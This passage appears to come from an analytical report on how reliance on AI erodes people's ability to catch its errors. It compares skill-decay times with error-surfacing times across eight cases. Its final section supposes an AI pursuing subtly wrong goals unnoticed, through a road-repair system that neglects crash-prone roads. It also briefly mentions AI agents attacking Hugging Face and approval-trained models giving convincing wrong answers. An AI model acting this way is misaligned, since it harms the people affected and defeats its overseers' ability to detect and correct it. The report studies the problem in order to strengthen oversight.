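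Two other reviews differ on how much time matters. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drawing on 457 reports, found that losses grow steadily. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after 13 months. In the simple model, these correspond to a T of about 9 and 19 months. But the review covers skills with a physical component, not the skill of judging someone else's work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* reports a smaller average loss, 0.38 standard deviations, and no clear linear relationship with the length of the break.

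Most of the people in these studies had learned a skill recently and then stopped using it completely. A radiologist with 15 years' experience who starts using AI would probably lose skill more slowly, because she learned long ago and has not stopped completely. Earlier reviews summarised by Arthur and colleagues support this, ranking continued practice well after first success as the best protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues could hardly test this, since most of the studies they analysed did not report such practice.

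None of these reviews measured how well people catch a machine's errors. *AI as Teammate* cites two studies in which people who relied more on AI were less accurate at detecting its errors but no less confident. If that holds generally, reviewers can't count on a drop in their own confidence to warn them when errors surface late.

### How quickly lost skill returns

A warning is more useful if people can relearn quickly. Arthur and colleagues note that armies expect reservists to need only a limited refresher when called up. However, research on military tasks such as operating a tank's gun or missile launcher found that soldiers lost these skills without practice, and that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore them. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation that analyses nearly the same data as the 2025 review, cites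 this research.

The Finnish accountants needed about two years to rebuild their knowledge, even with manuals, old client records and compulsory courses. The experienced Norwegian colonoscopists showed no significant loss once they no longer had the AI, so any skill they might have lost while using it had probably returned. American nuclear regulators assume that reactor operators recover quickly from short breaks. A licensed operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming, according to Gan and Gan. The 40 hours is the regulator's judgement of what is enough, not a measured recovery time.

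Lapsed habits of attention might therefore return within days or weeks, while lost knowledge can take years to rebuild. The evidence for this difference is thin because the cases differ in many other ways. *Procedural skill retention and decay* also warns that researchers need to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test.

### Models in which reliance grows

People who find a system useful tend to hand over more work to it, which speeds up the loss of skill, but the simple model treats T as fixed. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this with a person's skill, which grows with practice and fades as they delegate, and the share of work they delegate, which grows when the AI is better than they are. Park and colleagues used four sets of existing results to estimate how fast skill fades.

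| People | Loss used in the estimate | T that follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils using a chatbot | 17% after four sessions | About 21 sessions |
| Polish colonoscopists | 21% after 12 weeks | About a year |
| Drivers using satellite navigation | About 30% over three years | About eight years |
| Airline pilots | 38% over about 20 years | About 42 years |

These values suggest how widely T could vary, but they are too uncertain to treat as measurements. Each comes from a single data point, and Park and colleagues concede that one data point can't test a curve. The pupils failed to learn a skill rather than forgetting one, and the fall in Poland may not have been a loss of skill. Park and colleagues assumed that nearly all the pilots had once been able to do the tasks, so they treated a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill.

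In one simulation study, human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of an expert's ability, instead of declining gradually. The researchers call this threshold a hypothesis. In their model, people whose skill is near zero take extremely long to recover, because learning depends on the skill a person already has. That assumption would also make every beginner's progress very slow, but Amy, the accountant who had never done the work by hand, did learn it.

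*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that fast feedback may not prevent skill loss. In its model, people see immediately whether the AI's work or their own is better, and they rely more on whichever did better. In one example, a learner with a skill of 0.4, where 1 is mastery, starts by handing 30% of the work to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Results improve at first, but the learner delegates more, practises less and eventually loses the skill entirely. The work is then only as good as the AI's, whereas the same learner without AI would have approached mastery.

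A better AI makes this outcome more likely and makes delegating look successful for longer. The model isn't fitted to data, but it shows why people can lose their skills even when errors surface quickly, since feedback on today's output doesn't show what they will be able to do next year.

### The eight cases compared

In the table, "measured" means researchers counted or timed something, "reported" means people described it from memory, and "disputed" means the evidence has another plausible explanation.

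| Case | What people lost | How long it took | How it came to light | Surfacing time of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Navigation and fault diagnosis without automation (poor performance measured, earlier level unknown) | Unknown, probably years | Researchers switched off the automation in simulators | Seconds to minutes (measured) |
| Accountants | Knowledge of depreciation (reported) | Up to seven years (reported) | The firm withdrew the software | Months to a year (reported) |
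| Colonoscopy | Finding adenomas unaided (disputed) | About three months (disputed) | A trial left the AI off on some days | Unknown, probably years |
| Mammography | Noticing cancers that the AI missed (measured) | Present in the first test with AI (measured) | Researchers chose cases that the AI had got wrong | Up to two years for many cancers (measured) |
| Airport screening | Attention to rare threats (measured) | Within one experiment (measured) | Researchers varied how often threats appeared | Seconds for planted threats (measured), unknown for real ones |
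| Students and programmers | Skill they would otherwise have gained (measured) | Half an hour to four lessons (measured) | Tests without AI, with a comparison group | Unknown outside the experiments |
| Code review | Comments from human reviewers (measured), skill (unknown) | About two years (measured) | Researchers counted reviews | Hours for some crashes (reported), unknown for hidden faults |
| Question sites and search | New public questions (measured), ability to notice errors (unknown) | Under four years (measured) | Public counts of questions | Unknown |

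Nobody has measured both T and L for the same kind of error in any of these cases, so comparing them takes judgement. Attention seems to fade much faster than errors surface. The readers in Taib's study missed more cancers as soon as they had AI readings, and people supervising an automatic system in the 1993 experiment became less watchful within about 20 minutes. Most errors take longer than that to surface. Attention may also come back quickly, but only if something prompts people to look harder.

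Skill fades more slowly, so errors have more time to surface. Errors that crash code or leave invoices unpaid probably do surface in time. Colonoscopy is the clearest candidate for a case where errors take much longer to surface than skill takes to fade. If the fall in detection in Poland was real, it happened within months, whereas a missed adenoma might show up as cancer years later. Adenoma detection rates give clinics some earlier warning.

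Some of the errors the accountants made after losing FAMSyst surfaced within months. But while the program was running, it made almost no errors, so they had no warning that their skills were fading. A system that rarely fails can therefore hide a loss of skill even in a trade where mistakes show up quickly.

In a cockpit, a mistake shows within seconds, but it can kill everyone on board before anyone retrains. The wider industry also had warnings from simulators but acted slowly. The simple model's least realistic assumption may be that managers start retraining as soon as they learn of a problem.

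T has little meaning for students, because they catch very few errors to begin with. The same can be true of experienced people. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that experts over-rely on AI in work slightly outside their field, such as when a developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

### Three arguments for worrying less

Sceptics can point out that deskilling is easy to find by testing people without the tool. The cases support this, since the weaknesses of pilots, pupils and programmers were plain within hours of the automation being switched off. Tests can also reveal lost skill without waiting for errors to surface. If the bridge office tested its reviewers every year, the first test would find them catching about 56% of errors. If it tested them every three months, the first test would find them catching 73%. Neither test would depend on rust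 to expose the errors they had missed.

Reactor operators already take a test every year, according to Gan and Gan, but AccComp never tested its accountants. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for making sure that pilots who used automation could still fly by hand, and that it was poorly placed to determine how often they flew by hand.

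The tests also need to be large. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones could distinguish reviewers who catch half of all errors from those who catch 90%. It couldn't reliably detect a drop from 50% to about 45%, which is roughly the decline after one period without practice in their simulation.

Testing people with the tool switched off won't always reveal a weakness. Taib's readers showed theirs only when the AI was on and wrong, so an organisation looking for this kind of weakness also has to plant errors in the AI's output.

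A different argument is that losing an old skill often doesn't matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix it if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can handle many of those complications with the newer techniques.

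This is one surgeon's recollection, without figures, and it refers to "many" complications, not all. But the argument is sound for a skill that people needed only for a job that a tool now does reliably. Some of the pilots' lost skills may be of this kind, because a crew that never has to navigate by radio beacons loses little by being bad at it. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation similarly stopped paying for practice.

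The argument is weaker when people need the old skill to notice that the tool is wrong. Surgeons using newer tools can still see when a patient is bleeding, but a colonoscopist who can't find polyps unaided won't see the ones the software misses. Airline crews still need to recognise a false airspeed reading, even if they never navigate by radio beacons again.

Chehade's example also leaves out the years before the new techniques could handle their own complications, when patients depended on surgeons who still had the old skill. AccComp had already lost the equivalent skill when it lost the program, so it had to pay consultants from the program's maker.

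People who give up one skill can also put the time into another. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. When the AI could do only one of the two jobs and people spent all the time they saved on the other, their combined skill ended up slightly higher than before. When the AI could do both, people lost both skills. This is a simulation, but it shows that the sceptics' argument depends on some valuable work remaining for people to practise.

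The remaining argument is that small, frequent failures keep people alert, and there is good evidence for a version of it. Participants in the 1993 experiment noticed more failures when the system's reliability kept changing, and the new airport screeners improved after a run of images with many banned objects. In Park and colleagues' simulations, people kept 2.7 times as much skill when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time as when it never failed.

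Despite that ratio, skill rose only from 0.127 to 0.346 on a scale from 0 to 1, so people had still lost most of it. The simulated failures were also outages, which forced people to do the work themselves. Real AI errors often look like ordinary answers, and an unnoticed error gives people no practice and doesn't make them more alert. The 2005 search experiment showed that noticing common errors doesn't prepare people for rare errors of a different kind.

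The value of human skill also depends on how failures are spread over time. Gan and Gan simulate a checker that is out of action a fifth of the time. When outages occur at random, a first unit of human skill is worth 2.46 in their units, whether or not the checker is working. When outages are fewer but longer, it is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 during an outage. An organisation that has occasional long failures therefore has less reason to keep people in practice before one begins. Developers also try to remove the small failures first, since customers complain about those.

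### When no later event reveals the error

When a patient develops bowel cancer, doctors have a reason to ask whether someone missed something. An AI system whose goals are slightly wrong might never cause an event that prompts that question. For example, a city might use an AI system to choose which roads to repair and judge it partly by the number of complaints. The system could come to favour busy streets, where residents complain about potholes, slightly too much, so that quiet bends, where worn surfaces cause crashes, wait longer for repairs. Each plan would look sensible, drivers would crash on those bends as they did before, and nobody could tell which crashes a repair would have prevented.

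In the model, L then has no limit, so the warning never arrives and the reviewers' catch rate falls to its floor. A larger T, which means skills fade more slowly, delays this by a few years but doesn't prevent it.

The city could still detect the extra crashes by comparing its crash statistics with those of similar cities that don't use the system, much as researchers compared American veterans' hospitals with and without AI devices. But somebody would have to suspect a problem, and some cities would still have to be choosing repairs another way. If every city bought the same system, each could compare its crashes only with its own old records, and a change in traffic or weather could explain any difference.

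Fixing errors as they surface can make it harder to see that people still need practice at catching them. If 90 of every 100 errors surface and the developer stops the system from making those, it makes a tenth as many errors. But none of the remaining errors surface, so managers see a perfect record and have no reason to pay for human practice.

Much of this is argument rather than evidence. Experiments have shown that people miss errors in AI systems that are usually right, and one experiment with older models showed that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. None of the eight cases involves an AI system that pursued slightly wrong goals for years without anyone noticing. The lack of examples isn't evidence for or against the worry, because a case becomes known only once someone notices it.

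The published models don't settle this question either. Gan and Gan exclude unknown kinds of failure and errors that people could not evaluate. Huang and Vishnoi's main model assumes that learners get accurate feedback on the AI's work, though the paper also examines versions in which they misjudge how well the AI performs.

Some AI misbehaviour has surfaced quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents within days. It had been harmed and had its own means of finding out. But an error like the road system's does a little harm to each of many people, none of whom loses enough to investigate.

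Researchers could test part of the argument without waiting for a real case. They could train a harmless system with a small, deliberate bias, give it to several teams, and record how long each team took to suspect something. If teams that had relied on AI for years took longer than teams that had not, reliance would be lengthening L as well as lowering the catch rate. The experiment would cover only biases the researchers had thought of, and if a team never noticed the bias, the researchers would learn only that L was longer than the experiment.
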